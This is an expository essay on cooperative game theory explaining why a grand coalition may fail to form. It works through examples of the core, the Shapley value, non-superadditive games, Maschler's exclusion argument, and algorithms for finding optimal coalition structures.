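# Why a grand coalition may fail to form, and how the theory of coalition structures explains it

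## Cooperative games and the usual case for the grand coalition

Cooperative game theory studies players who can sign binding contracts. Its models leave out most of what the rest of game theory studies, such as who moves first and which strategies each player has. They assign each group of players a single number, the total it can obtain by working together. The central question is usually how the players will, or should, divide what they earn. Most writers have answered it assuming that everybody joins one group. But parliaments split into government and opposition, and countries form separate trade blocs. A smaller branch of the theory studies players who stay divided.

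### A game with three players

A coalition is a group of players who act together and share what they obtain. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can obtain by itself. The grand coalition, N, contains all the players. Payoffs here are money or something that works like money. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded the field, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that every participant wants a single commodity that anyone can divide and transfer freely. One number per coalition is therefore enough, because the members can split the total however they like by paying one another. Economists call these transfers side payments.

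The lecture notes *The Core* include an example with players A, B and C. A player alone gets 0, A and B together get 90, A and C get 80, B and C get 70, and all three get 120.

A coalition structure is a partition of the players, so each player belongs to exactly one coalition. Three players can form five such structures. If all three join together, the total is 120. If one pair forms and the third player stays alone, the total is 90, 80 or 70, depending on the pair. If everyone stays alone, it is 0. Aumann and Drèze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), call a structure efficient when no other partition has a higher total. The grand coalition is therefore the only efficient structure in this example.

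A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the player raises a coalition's worth by joining it. This amount depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, C adds 80 to A alone, but only 30 to A and B together. Two players are symmetric if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. A and B are not quite symmetric, since A adds 80 to C and B adds 70. A null player adds nothing to any coalition. A fourth player D would be null if every coalition had the same worth with or without D.

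The example has one more property that matters for everything below. A game is superadditive if two disjoint coalitions never lose total worth by merging:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all disjoint S and T.

The standard reason for expecting this is that a merged group can always carry on doing what its two parts did separately, as Humphreys explains in *Coalitions* (2008), a review for political scientists. Aumann and Drèze were less sure, because merging can itself reduce what the group earns. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker condition, calling a game cohesive if N is worth at least as much as the coalitions in any partition of it combined. Suppose A and B could earn 10 each alone but quarrel so badly that they earn only 15 as a pair. The game would no longer be superadditive, but it would still be cohesive, because N's worth of 120 would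 still exceed the total of every other partition.

### Two ways to divide 120

The core is the set of payoff divisions under which no coalition can make all its members better off by leaving. In the example, an equal split of 40 each is not in the core, because A and B receive 80 together but could get 90 by leaving. Aumann, in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), credits the first explicit definition to Donald Gillies, though von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used the idea.

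For a division to be in the core, A and B must together receive at least 90, A and C at least 80, and B and C at least 70. Adding these requirements counts every player twice, so twice the total payout must be at least 240. The total payout is 120, and twice that is exactly 240, so each pair must receive exactly what it could earn alone. C therefore gets 120 − 90 = 30, B gets 120 − 80 = 40 and A gets 120 − 70 = 50. The core is the single division (50, 40, 30).

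The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is based on players' contributions instead of their threats. Each player receives the marginal contribution they make when they join those already present, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
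| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

With n players, and s for the size of a coalition S, the same calculation reads

φᵢ = Σ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which i arrives right after the other members of S and before everyone else. What recommends the formula is that no other rule meets four requirements at once, which the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* lists: the payoffs add up to v(N), null players get nothing, symmetric players get the same, and the payoff from two games added together is the sum of the payoffs from each.

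None of these requirements concerns whether players could gain by leaving. The Shapley value gives A and B a total of 85, but they could get 90 on their own, so it lies outside the core. The same thing happens in the main example of *Cooperative Games*, where three adventurers share 1,000 gold coins. The Shapley value gives two of them 350 and 450, a total of 800, but that pair could get 900 without the third.

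### The argument for one big coalition

In a superadditive game, merging two coalitions in a partition never lowers the total value. Repeated merging turns any partition of the players into the grand coalition, so v(N) is at least as high as the total value of any partition.

Now suppose A and B have formed a pair and split their 90 as 50 and 40, leaving C with nothing. The grand coalition would earn 30 more. If the players divided that 30 equally, their payoffs would be 60, 50 and 10, and all three would be better off. The same is true of any partition that earns less than v(N), because the grand coalition can give each player their current payoff plus an equal share of the difference. Players who can bargain freely would not refuse this gain, so they should end up in the grand coalition.

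Aumann and Drèze concede that the case for the grand coalition sounds "rather compelling" in superadditive games. In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) connect it with the idea, which economists associate with Ronald Coase, that the outcome will be efficient when everyone has complete information and nothing restricts the contracts they can write. They say much of cooperative theory rests on this presumption.

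This argument depends on several premises, though. The merging step assumes superadditivity, although cohesiveness would also suffice. The sharing step needs unrestricted side payments. If law or custom forced the grand coalition to pay each member 40, A and B would lose by admitting C, and the coalition could not use the extra 30 to compensate them. The sharing step also needs binding agreements, because C's promise to accept 10 is worth little to A and B if C can renegotiate after joining.

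The usual case also assumes, less visibly, that nobody gains by shutting somebody out. The calculation above gave A and B their 90 first and then offered them more. If instead nobody has signed anything yet, and everyone expects the grand coalition to divide its worth according to the Shapley value, A and B can expect 85 with C and 90 without C. A defender of the usual case could reply that A and B can sign first and then admit C on their own terms. That works if their pact holds while they negotiate with C, but Aumann and Drèze doubt that players would count on it. Once the third player joins the negotiations, they write, "anything can happen", and the first two may prefer not to invite the third.

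Finally, the argument depends on each coalition having a fixed worth, whatever the other players do and however they group themselves. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, points out that this assumption excludes much of what economists study, such as competition between companies and trade between nations. When one coalition's payoff depends on the others, a player may do best by staying out and benefiting from what the rest produce, as in Maskin's three-player example.

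### Efficient, stable, and formed

People who say that the grand coalition is the natural outcome may mean that it has the highest total, that no group would want to leave it, or that the players will form it. These are separate claims, and the example shows how one can be true while another is false if the pairs keep their worths and only the worth of all three changes.

| Worth of all three | Partition with the highest total | Core | Shapley value |
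|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Grand coalition | Many divisions | (55, 50, 45), in the core |
| 120 | Grand coalition | Only (50, 40, 30) | (45, 40, 35), outside the core |
| 110 | Grand coalition | Empty | (41⅔, 36⅔, 31⅔) |
| 85 | A and B together, C alone: 90 | Empty | (33⅓, 28⅓, 23⅓) |

The row for 110 is a problem for the usual case. The game is still superadditive, and the grand coalition still has the highest total by a margin of 20. But the three pairs together need 240 and twice the payout is only 220, so under every possible division at least one pair would do better to leave. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* generalizes this to three symmetric players who earn nothing alone. If each pair is worth a and all three are worth b, superadditivity requires only that b be at least a, while a non-empty core requires b to be at least 3a/2. With any number of symmetric players, the condition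 for a non-empty core is that no smaller coalition is worth more per member than the grand coalition.

For games without that symmetry, Olga Bondareva and Shapley found a test in the 1960s. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. All members of a coalition spend the same fraction of their time in it, and the coalition earns that fraction of its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when the coalitions cannot earn more than v(N) in total under any such timetable. In the example, each pair can run half the time, so together the pairs earn half of their combined worth of 240, or 120. The core is therefore non-empty if the grand coalition is worth 120, but empty if it is worth 110. The usual case for the grand coalition relies only on merging coalitions, which never produces these half-time pairs.

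Efficiency and stability are not enough to predict whether the players will form the grand coalition. Suppose that in the game where the grand coalition is worth 110, A and B pair up and split their 90 as 50 and 40. C, who has nothing, can offer B 45 out of the 70 they would earn together. A, now left out, can offer C 30 out of 80, which would leave B looking for a partner. We cannot tell from the empty core where this bargaining will end. It might even end in the grand coalition, if the players tire of bargaining or face a deadline. A large core does not guarantee the grand coalition either. When the grand coalition is worth 150, there are many divisions that nobody could improve on by leaving, but A and B may already have signed a contract before C arrives, or the three may never agree on which of those divisions to adopt.

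Cohesiveness guarantees that N has the highest total. Treating N as the equilibrium coalition too requires a large extra assumption. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory*, from Ohio State University, conflate the two claims in the sentence that cohesiveness "guarantees that the equilibrium coalition is the one that should form". Humphreys thinks that cooperative theorists put little emphasis on which groups actually form because they assumed that players would realise all the gains from cooperation.

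### What it means for a partition to beat the grand coalition

A partition of the players can earn more in total than the grand coalition. In the last row of the table, A and B as a pair and C alone earn a total of 90, while the grand coalition earns 85. Béal and colleagues give an example in which three players own parts of a transport network. They earn 6 as one coalition but can earn 7 by splitting up, with one player earning 3 alone and the other two earning 4 together, because the two groups can ship goods at the same time. Superadditivity fails in games like these, so the usual case for the grand coalition does not apply.

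A higher total can still leave some players worse off. In the game with 85, C would get 23⅓ from the Shapley value in the grand coalition but gets 0 alone. A and B cannot compensate C in Aumann and Drèze's model, because each coalition divides exactly its own worth among its own members.

Some players may also prefer to leave the grand coalition even when this lowers the total payoff. In the original game, where all three players together earn 120, suppose the players expect the Shapley value. A and B then gain 5 between them by leaving, but C loses 35, so the total falls by 30. Aumann and Drèze, who credit the argument to Michael Maschler, use it to explain how inefficient coalition structures could arise even in superadditive games, where merging never lowers the total.

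The two senses require different information. One can compare totals from the worths alone, but comparing what insiders get requires a view about how the grand coalition would have divided its earnings. If A and B had expected 50 and 40, the core division, they would have had nothing to gain by leaving. At least one such division exists when the core is non-empty. When the core is empty, some group can do better outside, whatever the division. So when players split up, one cannot tell from the split alone whether they have avoided waste or caused it.

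Cooperative game theory has dealt with insiders who gain at an outsider's expense from the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's simplest case beyond two players was a three-person zero-sum game, in which any two players can profit by combining against the third. They expected a pair to form, though they thought no theory could predict which one. According to TU Delft's slides *An Introduction to N-Person Games* (2010), however, they held that the grand coalition should always form. The passage on pairs does not support that, but it should not be applied to three-person games in general, because it concerns zero-sum games, where joining all three players creates nothing to share.

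Maskin complains that later theorists stopped asking whether the grand coalition forms. Even those who allowed for effects between coalitions, he writes, assumed "as a matter of definition" that it always does, although in most settings several smaller coalitions form. His criticism is fair to the work he has in mind, which extends the Shapley value and similar concepts to games with such effects, but too harsh on the field as a whole. Aumann and Drèze had dropped the assumption four decades earlier for games without such effects.

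## When separate groups produce more in total

The usual case for the grand coalition assumes that merging two coalitions never lowers their total. Aumann and Drèze ended their 1974 paper by discussing why this sometimes fails. They write that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or that the players may not want to do it. If the obstacle is large enough, the game is no longer superadditive, and several separate coalitions may earn more in total than the grand coalition.

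### How merging can lower the total

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of coordination. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, mention communication costs and antitrust penalties, and add the cost of planning. In their setting, companies pool their tasks and resources, and a coalition earns whatever its joint plan brings in. A larger pool is harder to plan for, so if computing is expensive or time is short, two small coalitions with good plans can earn more than one large coalition with a poor plan.

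The law can also forbid a coalition. If the law forbids coalitions of five or more players, Aumann and Drèze would set v(S) = −∞ for every coalition of that size. This does not work for every law. Suppose four companies may merge only if at least three separate companies remain. A and B may then merge if C and D stay apart, but not if C and D have already merged, so no single number can describe what A and B can earn together.

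Two coalitions that are free to work together may also lose by doing so if one must compensate the other and the law forbids or taxes the payment.

Aumann and Drèze's last cause needs no outside obstacle. For example, two independent farmers merge their farms and share the proceeds. Each then works with less care and energy, so total output may fall even though they can divide the labour more efficiently.

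Suppose each of two farmers can put in e units of effort to grow a crop worth 10e, with toil that is a burden equal to e²/2. A farmer working alone chooses e = 10, grows 100 and bears a burden of 50, which leaves 50 for each farmer and 100 for the two together. If they merge, the division of labour raises each farmer's crop to 11e, and they split the total crop equally. An extra unit of effort now adds 11 to the total crop but only 5.5 to the share of the farmer who makes it, so each chooses e = 5.5. Together they grow 121 and bear a burden of 30.25, which leaves 90.75. The merger lowers the total by 9.25 even though each unit of effort is 10% more productive. In this example, merging raises the total only if productivity rises by more than about 15%.

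The farmers could do better together under a different contract. If they bound themselves to 11 units of effort each, they would be left with 121, more than the 100 they earned apart, but someone would have to observe and enforce their effort. They could also agree that each keeps their own crop and earn 100 as before, but they would then be two coalitions again, since the members of a coalition share what they obtain. So whether a game is superadditive depends partly on what counts as a coalition. Superadditivity is nearly automatic if a coalition is any group that can sign any contract, including one to work separately, but it can easily fail if membership means sharing the proceeds.

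### Why these causes belong in the worths

Aumann and Drèze reject what they call the traditional explanations for why players form separate coalitions. These explanations leave the worths of coalitions unchanged and say that players cannot communicate, that the law keeps them apart, or that they have personal ties to some people and not to others.

Their objection to the first two is that if something stops a coalition from forming, its members can't credibly threaten to form it, so the obstacle should lower that coalition's worth. Take the three players from before, where A and B could earn 90 as a pair, and suppose the law forbids that pair. If the law is used only to explain why A and B are in separate coalitions, and the 90 stays in the model, then B can still demand more from C by threatening to join A. C has no reason to take this threat seriously, because the law forbids B from carrying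 it out. Communication difficulties that keep A and B from forming a pair undermine the threat in the same way.

Most people would give up some money to stay with their friends. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that they choose whom to deal with out of friendship or patriotism but would break up the group for any material gain, because friendship would then matter only when the money was equal. Even for people with such preferences, Aumann and Drèze think it arbitrary to let one part of a person's preferences determine the coalition and another part determine the payoff.

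All three causes then explain why some coalitions are worth less than their parts, and this in turn explains why the players divide. Later writers have sometimes blurred the distinction between these causes and outside reasons for coalition structures. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) lists legal prohibition and the impossibility of communication among Aumann and Drèze's outside reasons, but Aumann and Drèze gave them as reasons for a game not to be superadditive. A modeller who follows the later reading may leave forbidden coalitions in the game as threats.

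### The highest total that any partition can reach

Once the worths reflect these obstacles, one can ask how much a group could earn if it were free to split up. The superadditive cover of a game, written v̂, assigns each coalition S this amount:

v̂(S) = the maximum of v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ) over all partitions of S into coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ.

In the earlier game, v̂(N) is 90, because A and B earn 90 as a pair, while all three players together earn 85 and a single player earns nothing. The cover is always superadditive, since two groups that merge can keep the partitions they had. It is also the smallest superadditive game in which no coalition is worth less than in the original game.

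A coalition structure is efficient if its coalitions earn v̂(N) in total. The grand coalition is efficient when v(N) = v̂(N), that is, when the game is cohesive. Subadditive games are the opposite extreme. Every merger lowers the total, so the efficient structure keeps every player separate. In most of the games that interest Sandholm and colleagues, some mergers help and others hurt, and nobody knows in advance which.

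When v̂(N) is greater than v(N), Aumann and Drèze expect some structure other than the grand coalition to form, but they do not predict that it will be the efficient one. Poor communication is a major reason games fail to be superadditive, and it may also keep the players from finding or agreeing on the efficient structure.

### Two games in which pairs do best

In the pairs game, coalitions of one, two, three, four and five players are worth 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The second member of a coalition adds 3, and every later member adds 1. Four players earn 8 in total as two pairs but only 6 as a grand coalition. If each coalition shares equally, each player gets 2 in a pair and 1.5 in the grand coalition, so all four are better off in pairs.

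The other example is a weighted voting game, in which each player has a weight and a coalition obtains 1 if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota and 0 otherwise. Most work on these games concerns parliaments, where the quota is usually more than half of the total weight. Two separate coalitions cannot both reach such a quota, so the game is superadditive. *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games* (Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings, 2008) is motivated by teams of robots and software agents, where the weights are resources and the quota is what a task requires, which may be a small part of the total. If four players each have weight 1 and the quota is 2, two separate pairs complete two tasks, but the grand coalition completes only one because everybody works on the same task.

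| Partition of four players | Total in the pairs game | Total in the quota game |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 6 | 1 |
| Three together, one alone | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Two pairs | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One pair, two alone | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Everyone alone | 4 | 0 |

With n equal players and a quota of q, the best partition contains n/q winning coalitions, rounded down. Several coalitions can also win at once when the weights are unequal. Elkind and her co-authors give an example with three players of weights 1, 1 and 2 and a quota of 2. The two light players win together, the heavy player wins alone, and the total is again 2.

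As with the farmers, the grand coalition's worth in the quota game depends on what a coalition is allowed to do. If four robots under one command may split into two teams and complete both tasks, the grand coalition is worth 2. Setting its worth at 1 assumes that a coalition works on only one task. That is reasonable if, say, each client hires one team for one job, but not for a company that can run two projects at once.

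### Players who add nothing

In the quota game, any one member of the grand coalition could leave without reducing its worth, since the other three still win. Leaving increases the total only if that player can produce something of value outside the coalition.

If player i moves from coalition S to coalition T, the total changes by

[v(T with i) − v(T)] − [v(S) − v(S without i)],

which is what i adds to the new coalition minus what i added to the old one. T can be empty, in which case i goes off alone. A member of the grand coalition in the quota game adds 0 there and earns 0 alone, so the departure of one player changes nothing. If two players leave together, the group they leave still earns 1 and they earn another 1. A player who adds nothing to a group therefore raises the total by leaving only if that player is worth something elsewhere, either alone or with others.

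A null player, by contrast, adds nothing to any group and earns nothing alone, so a partition's total is the same wherever the null player is placed. Null players therefore can never make a partition better in total than the grand coalition. The players in the quota game are not null, because each adds 1 by joining any player who is alone. A player can also reduce a group's worth, as C does in the game where A and B earn 90 together and all three players earn 85. The total rises by 5 when C leaves, even though C earns nothing alone.

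The formula also gives a quick test for efficiency. Aumann and Drèze apply it to a group of universities, some with one game theorist and others with none. If the game theorists are interchangeable and the structure is efficient, no game theorist can add more to a university that lacks one than to their own, because otherwise moving that person would raise the total. An inefficient structure can also pass this test, as the grand coalition does in the pairs game with four players. Each member adds 1 and would earn 1 alone, so no single move raises the total, but two players who leave together raise it by 2.

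The best partition can also isolate a player who belongs to all the most productive pairs. Airiau and Sen, in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure* (2010), describe a game with five players in which player 1 earns 4 alone and the others earn nothing alone. Player 1 and any partner earn 10.5, players 2 and 3 earn 8 together, players 4 and 5 earn 10 together, and any other pair earns 4. Every coalition of three or more earns 11. The best partition leaves player 1 alone, pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, and earns 22, twice as much as the grand coalition. Player 1 would add only 3 to the first pair or 1 to the second, less than the 4 it earns alone. Taking a partner from either pair would gain 6.5 but lose the 8 or 10 which that pair earns. Airiau and Sen think player 1 has a reasonable complaint about ending up with 4, and propose payments between coalitions to address it.

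### Groupings with reasons outside the game

None of this can explain a divided society if the game is superadditive, because the grand coalition then always has the highest total. Aumann and Drèze still thought coalition structures worth studying in such games, for two reasons. One is Maschler's argument about players who expect a better deal without the others. The other is that people form groups because of important considerations that the worths leave out. These considerations may be hard to measure or to communicate believably, or the players may have deliberately kept them out of the bargaining.

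Their example is the academic world, which is divided into countries. They write that this division is materially inefficient, since the United States could probably absorb all the academics of a small country such as Israel and pay each of them considerably more. The professors stay because they prefer to live in their own country, but when they negotiate their salaries, they may well mention what they could earn abroad.

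It is hard to include love of country in the worths as the sum of money that would just persuade each professor to move, because that sum is difficult to measure and colleagues can't check what a professor says about it. Aumann and Drèze think the most important difficulty may be that, if attachment to home entered the bargaining, the most attached professors would get the lowest salaries because their threats to leave would be the weakest. Everyone might agree that this should not happen. The natural model is then a game whose worths are in money, with the countries as a given coalition structure.

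The nucleolus is a division rule that minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition relative to what it could get by leaving, then the next largest, and so on. Assume in this model that what one Israeli professor can earn abroad does not depend on how many others go. The nucleolus then gives each professor their foreign salary minus a deduction that is the same for everyone, including those who would never leave. If three professors could earn 100, 80 and 60 abroad and their country has 180 to pay them, the total is 60 less than their combined offers, so each loses 20 and they receive 80, 60 and 40.

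This convincingly explains how salaries could depend on foreign offers that nobody accepts. It is weaker at explaining why the professors are divided into countries, because the model takes the countries as given and leaves out the love of country that holds them together. Reasons like this, which nobody can measure, could justify almost any partition.

Measuring these preferences could change whether the partition looks efficient. Suppose a professor produces 100 at home and could produce 150 abroad, but would need an extra 70 to be as happy there. Moving adds 50 in money but is a net loss of 20 after counting the professor's attachment to home. Merging the two countries' academics would then lower the true total, and the partition into countries might be efficient after all. If the professor needed only an extra 10, staying would be a real waste. So in some cases Aumann and Drèze's second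 reason is the same as their first, except that the worths leave out what the players lose by acting together. Telling which case applies requires knowing the players' preferences, and the point of the example is that these are hard to know.

Aumann and Drèze's argument is also in some tension with what they had written about personal ties. There they objected to using one part of a person's preferences for the coalition and another for the payoff, but here they do just that. They defend this by saying that the separation is no longer arbitrary, since the players themselves may have agreed on it, and that every model has to treat some similar things differently. They concede that they "cannot say exactly" which considerations belong on which side. The agreement to keep attachment out of bargaining is the strongest part of the argument, because one could check it. If the players have made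 such an agreement, salaries should follow outside offers and not depend on how much people want to stay.

### Finding the best partition

When the worths are known, finding an efficient structure is a matter of calculation. The difficulty is the number of partitions. There are 5 with three players, 15 with four, 115,975 with ten and about 1.4 billion with fifteen. Sandholm and colleagues count them by adding one player at a time. If Z(n, i) is the number of ways to divide n players into i coalitions, then

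Z(n, i) = i × Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1),

because the new player either joins one of i existing coalitions or starts a new one. They put the practical limit for checking every partition at around 15 players.

Symmetric players make the problem easy, since only the sizes of the coalitions matter. Ten players can split into groups of different sizes in only 42 ways, and there is no need to list even those. Let W(n) be the highest total that n symmetric players can earn, with W(0) = 0. Some coalition in the best partition has a size s, and the remaining players must themselves be divided in the best way, so

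W(n) = max over s from 1 to n of v(s) + W(n − s).

In the pairs game, W(1) = 1 and W(2) = 4. For three players, the choices s = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5. For four players they give:

- s = 1: 1 + W(3) = 6
- s = 2: 4 + W(2) = 8
- s = 3: 5 + W(1) = 6
- s = 4: 6

so W(4) = 8. For five players the best total is 9, from two pairs and a single player, while the grand coalition earns 7. A thousand symmetric players would require about half a million such comparisons, which a computer makes in a moment.

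The same idea works when the players differ, but the calculation must track who is in each group. For every coalition S, starting with the smallest, the calculation compares v(S) with the best total from splitting S in two, using the results already found for the two parts. The last step gives v̂(N), and tracing the choices backwards gives a partition that achieves this total. This method is called dynamic programming. The number of steps grows like 3ⁿ, because in each comparison every player is in one part, in the other part or outside S. For twenty players this is about 3.5 billion steps, compared with about 52 trillion partitions.

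*A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning* (Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues, 2015) traces the method to work from the 1980s and shows that two thirds of its operations are unnecessary. The paper combines the method with a search that groups partitions into classes by the sizes of their coalitions. For four players, these are the five classes in the table above. Adding up the highest worth among coalitions of each size in a class gives an upper limit on what any partition in that class can earn. If the limit is below a total already found, the search can skip the whole class.

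Such improvements have a limit. Michalak and colleagues point out that a method that always finds the best partition must look at the worth of every coalition, since any worth it skipped could change the answer. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 worths, or about a billion for thirty players. An older algorithm by Björklund and co-authors comes close to this minimum in theory, with a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ, but it is slow in practice because it multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits. Michalak and colleagues found that it would need more than five months for fifteen players, while their own method took a hundredth of a second.

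If most coalitions are worth nothing, one can list only the others, and the list may be short. Sandholm and colleagues prove that finding the best partition is still NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list, unless P = NP.

### Settling for a good partition

Sandholm and colleagues also asked how good a partition one can be sure of finding without checking them all. They assume that no coalition has a negative worth. Their method checks the grand coalition and every split of the players into two coalitions, a total of 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions. The best of these earns at least 1/n of the highest possible total. This is because every coalition appears in one of the partitions checked, so the best total found is at least as high as the worth of any single coalition. The optimal partition has at most n coalitions, so its total is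 at most n times the best total found.

For ten players, this means checking 512 partitions, or 0.44% of them. If the method also checks the partition in which everyone is alone, the guarantee improves from 1/n to 2/n. Sandholm and colleagues prove that no method can give any guarantee after checking fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions. They found the smallest search for only these two guarantees. Rahwan later found it for every other guarantee in *Minimum Search to Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation*.

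These guarantees are weak. In the quota game with ten players and a quota of two, each of the 512 partitions searched has at most two winning coalitions, so the method finds a total of 2 when the best is 5, which is well within the guarantee. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2009), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, object that the best partition can still be 12 times better than the one found by Sandholm and colleagues' method. With 24 players, for example, a guarantee of 2/n ensures only one twelfth of the best total.

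Exact methods can handle about 30 players, according to Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*. For larger groups, they propose a search called SALDAE. It starts from some partition, lists every partition that one merger or split would produce, and moves to the best of these, even if it is no better than the current one. It also records the best total so far. In the pairs game, three players together and one alone earn 6, and every single merger or split also leads to 6. A search that accepted only improvements would stop there, but SALDAE can continue and, with a second step, reach the two pairs, which earn 8. Whenever SALDAE finds a new best partition, it also explores the partitions between that one and the previous best.

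Taguelmimt and colleagues tested SALDAE on nine standard ways of generating worths, including benchmarks for disaster response and electric vehicles. It found good partitions quickly and compared well with earlier methods. It can run with thousands of players, but it cannot offer a general guarantee at that size. Sandholm and colleagues' result implies that such a guarantee for a thousand players would require checking 2⁹⁹⁹ partitions.

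Other recent work tries to avoid this limit by assuming that the worths follow a simple pattern. Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, assumes that a few separate teams each produce a fixed gain, that any coalition containing a whole team obtains its gain, and that every worth includes some random noise. He argues that simple methods will then very probably find a nearly optimal partition in polynomial time, while exact methods need exponential time. The result is of little use for games where separate groups produce more. In his model the grand coalition contains every team, so apart from the noise it already has the highest total, and one could find it without any search. The proof also has a gap. It limits a probability by adding up the chances that the noise is too large in each of up to n × 2ⁿ coalitions, but for ten players its own figures add up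 to more than 25, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) extends this approach to cases where chance also decides which coalitions are available.

All these methods require someone to calculate the coalitions' worths and search the partitions. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) is about how to share the calculation fairly among self-interested players. Sandholm and colleagues propose assigning parts of the search at random, so that everyone can expect the same amount of work. They also want a way to enforce the assignment, because they warn that self-interested players would otherwise look for the partitions that maximize their own payoffs, whatever the total.

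## When an added player brings less than an equal share

Players may also split up when the grand coalition has the highest total, because some of them earn more without the others. The standard example has three symmetric players. One player alone obtains 0, any pair 8 and all three 9. This 0–8–9 game is superadditive, and every partition other than the grand coalition earns 8 or less. Aumann and Drèze use it to present Maschler's argument that two players would still shut out the third.

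### Two players at lunch

Suppose players 1 and 2 are at lunch without player 3. They can form a pair and collect 4 each. If they invite player 3, all three will be in the same position and will presumably share the 9 equally, getting 3 each. Players 1 and 2 therefore leave player 3 out. Compared with the equal split, players 1 and 2 each gain 1, player 3 loses 3, and the total falls by 1.

The players may arrange the lunch deliberately. Aumann and Drèze argue that once players understand the game, they will try to meet in pairs and avoid negotiating as a group of three. Aumann and Drèze see the same behaviour in corporations, universities and international negotiations, where people look for the setting that favours them.

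Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, repeat the argument with a game in which a pair earns 60 and all three players together earn 72. Each member of the pair gets 30 instead of the 24 from an equal three-way split, but the total falls by 12. The loss is a sixth of what all three could earn, compared with a ninth in the 0–8–9 game.

The payoff of 3 each is a guess about how three-way talks would end, but the argument does not depend on that exact figure. All three players may share 9, or a pair may break away and share 8, so the players have at most 9 among them. If nothing distinguishes them, none can expect more than 3 on average, so a certain 4 is better. The argument is weaker when the players differ. If player 1 negotiates well enough to expect 4½ from open talks, player 1 has no reason to settle for 4 at lunch.

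Before anyone knows who will meet whom, the possibility of such lunches lowers all three players' expected payoffs. If each pair is equally likely to meet first, a player has a two-thirds chance of getting 4 and a one-third chance of getting nothing. The expected payoff is therefore 2⅔, less than the 3 each would get from an equal split of the grand coalition's worth. All three would gain from an enforceable ban on pairs, but they would have to negotiate it as a group of three, and any two of them could do better by leaving to form a pair.

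### The average-worth rule

The same reasoning applies to symmetric players in groups of any size. Let s players have the worth v(s), and let m be a newcomer's marginal contribution, so that v(s + 1) = v(s) + m. The insiders have m more to divide but must give the newcomer a share. As a group they gain if that share is less than m. Under an equal split, each insider's payoff changes by

(v(s) + m)/(s + 1) − v(s)/s = (m − v(s)/s)/(s + 1).

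The insiders therefore gain only if the newcomer's marginal contribution exceeds their current average worth, v(s)/s. In the 0–8–9 game, the third player adds 1 to a pair whose average worth is 4. The total rises from 8 to 9, but each insider's payoff changes by (1 − 4)/3 = −1, falling from 4 to 3.

The waste can be much larger than in the 0–8–9 game. If pairs earn 8 and single players nothing, a pair gains by keeping the third player out as long as all three together earn less than 12. If all three could earn 11.9, each insider would get 4 in the pair and about 3.97 in the grand coalition. Keeping the third player out would reduce the total by 3.9, almost a third, while each insider gained only about 0.03.

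Insiders can make a mistake if they consider only one newcomer at a time. Suppose a fourth player is also available, and all four together earn 20. Admitting one newcomer to a pair lowers the average worth from 4 to 3, but admitting two raises it to 5. So the insiders should compare the average worth of coalitions of every possible size.

The rule depends on equal sharing, as Ray and Vohra show with a variation in which one player, drawn at random, chooses a coalition. This "ringleader" must divide a fraction k of the coalition's worth equally among all members, including the ringleader, and keeps the rest. In the 0–8–9 game, the ringleader gets 8 − 4k from a pair and 9 − 6k from the grand coalition, so the grand coalition is better for the ringleader if k is below one half and a pair is better if k is above it. At k = 0 the ringleader keeps everything and so wants the largest total. As k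 rises, the average worth per member matters more to the ringleader. Ray and Vohra also survey bargaining models that derive the rule from the players' offers.

### Exclusion with and without waste

Members of a coalition compare what a newcomer would add with the coalition's current average worth per member. But admitting the newcomer raises the total worth across all players only if the newcomer adds more to the coalition than they could earn outside it. The table shows both comparisons.

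| Who joins a pair | Joining adds | Average worth before and after | Total if they stay out | Total if they join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third player in the 0–8–9 game | 1 | 4, then 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The third player in the three-player majority game | 0 | ½, then ⅓ | 1 | 1 |
| A third player in the pairs game | 1 | 2, then 1⅔ | 5 | 5 |
| Another pair in the pairs game | 2 | 2, then 1½ | 8 | 6 |

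In the three-player majority game, any two or three players obtain 1 and a single player obtains 0. The third player adds nothing to a pair, so leaving that player out changes how the money is divided but not the total. In the pairs game, a third member adds 1 to a pair, which is what that player earns alone, so the total is 5 either way. Merging two pairs, however, lowers the total by 2, as before.

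In every row, the insiders prefer to keep the newcomers out, but excluding them lowers the total in one row, leaves it unchanged in two, and raises it in the last.

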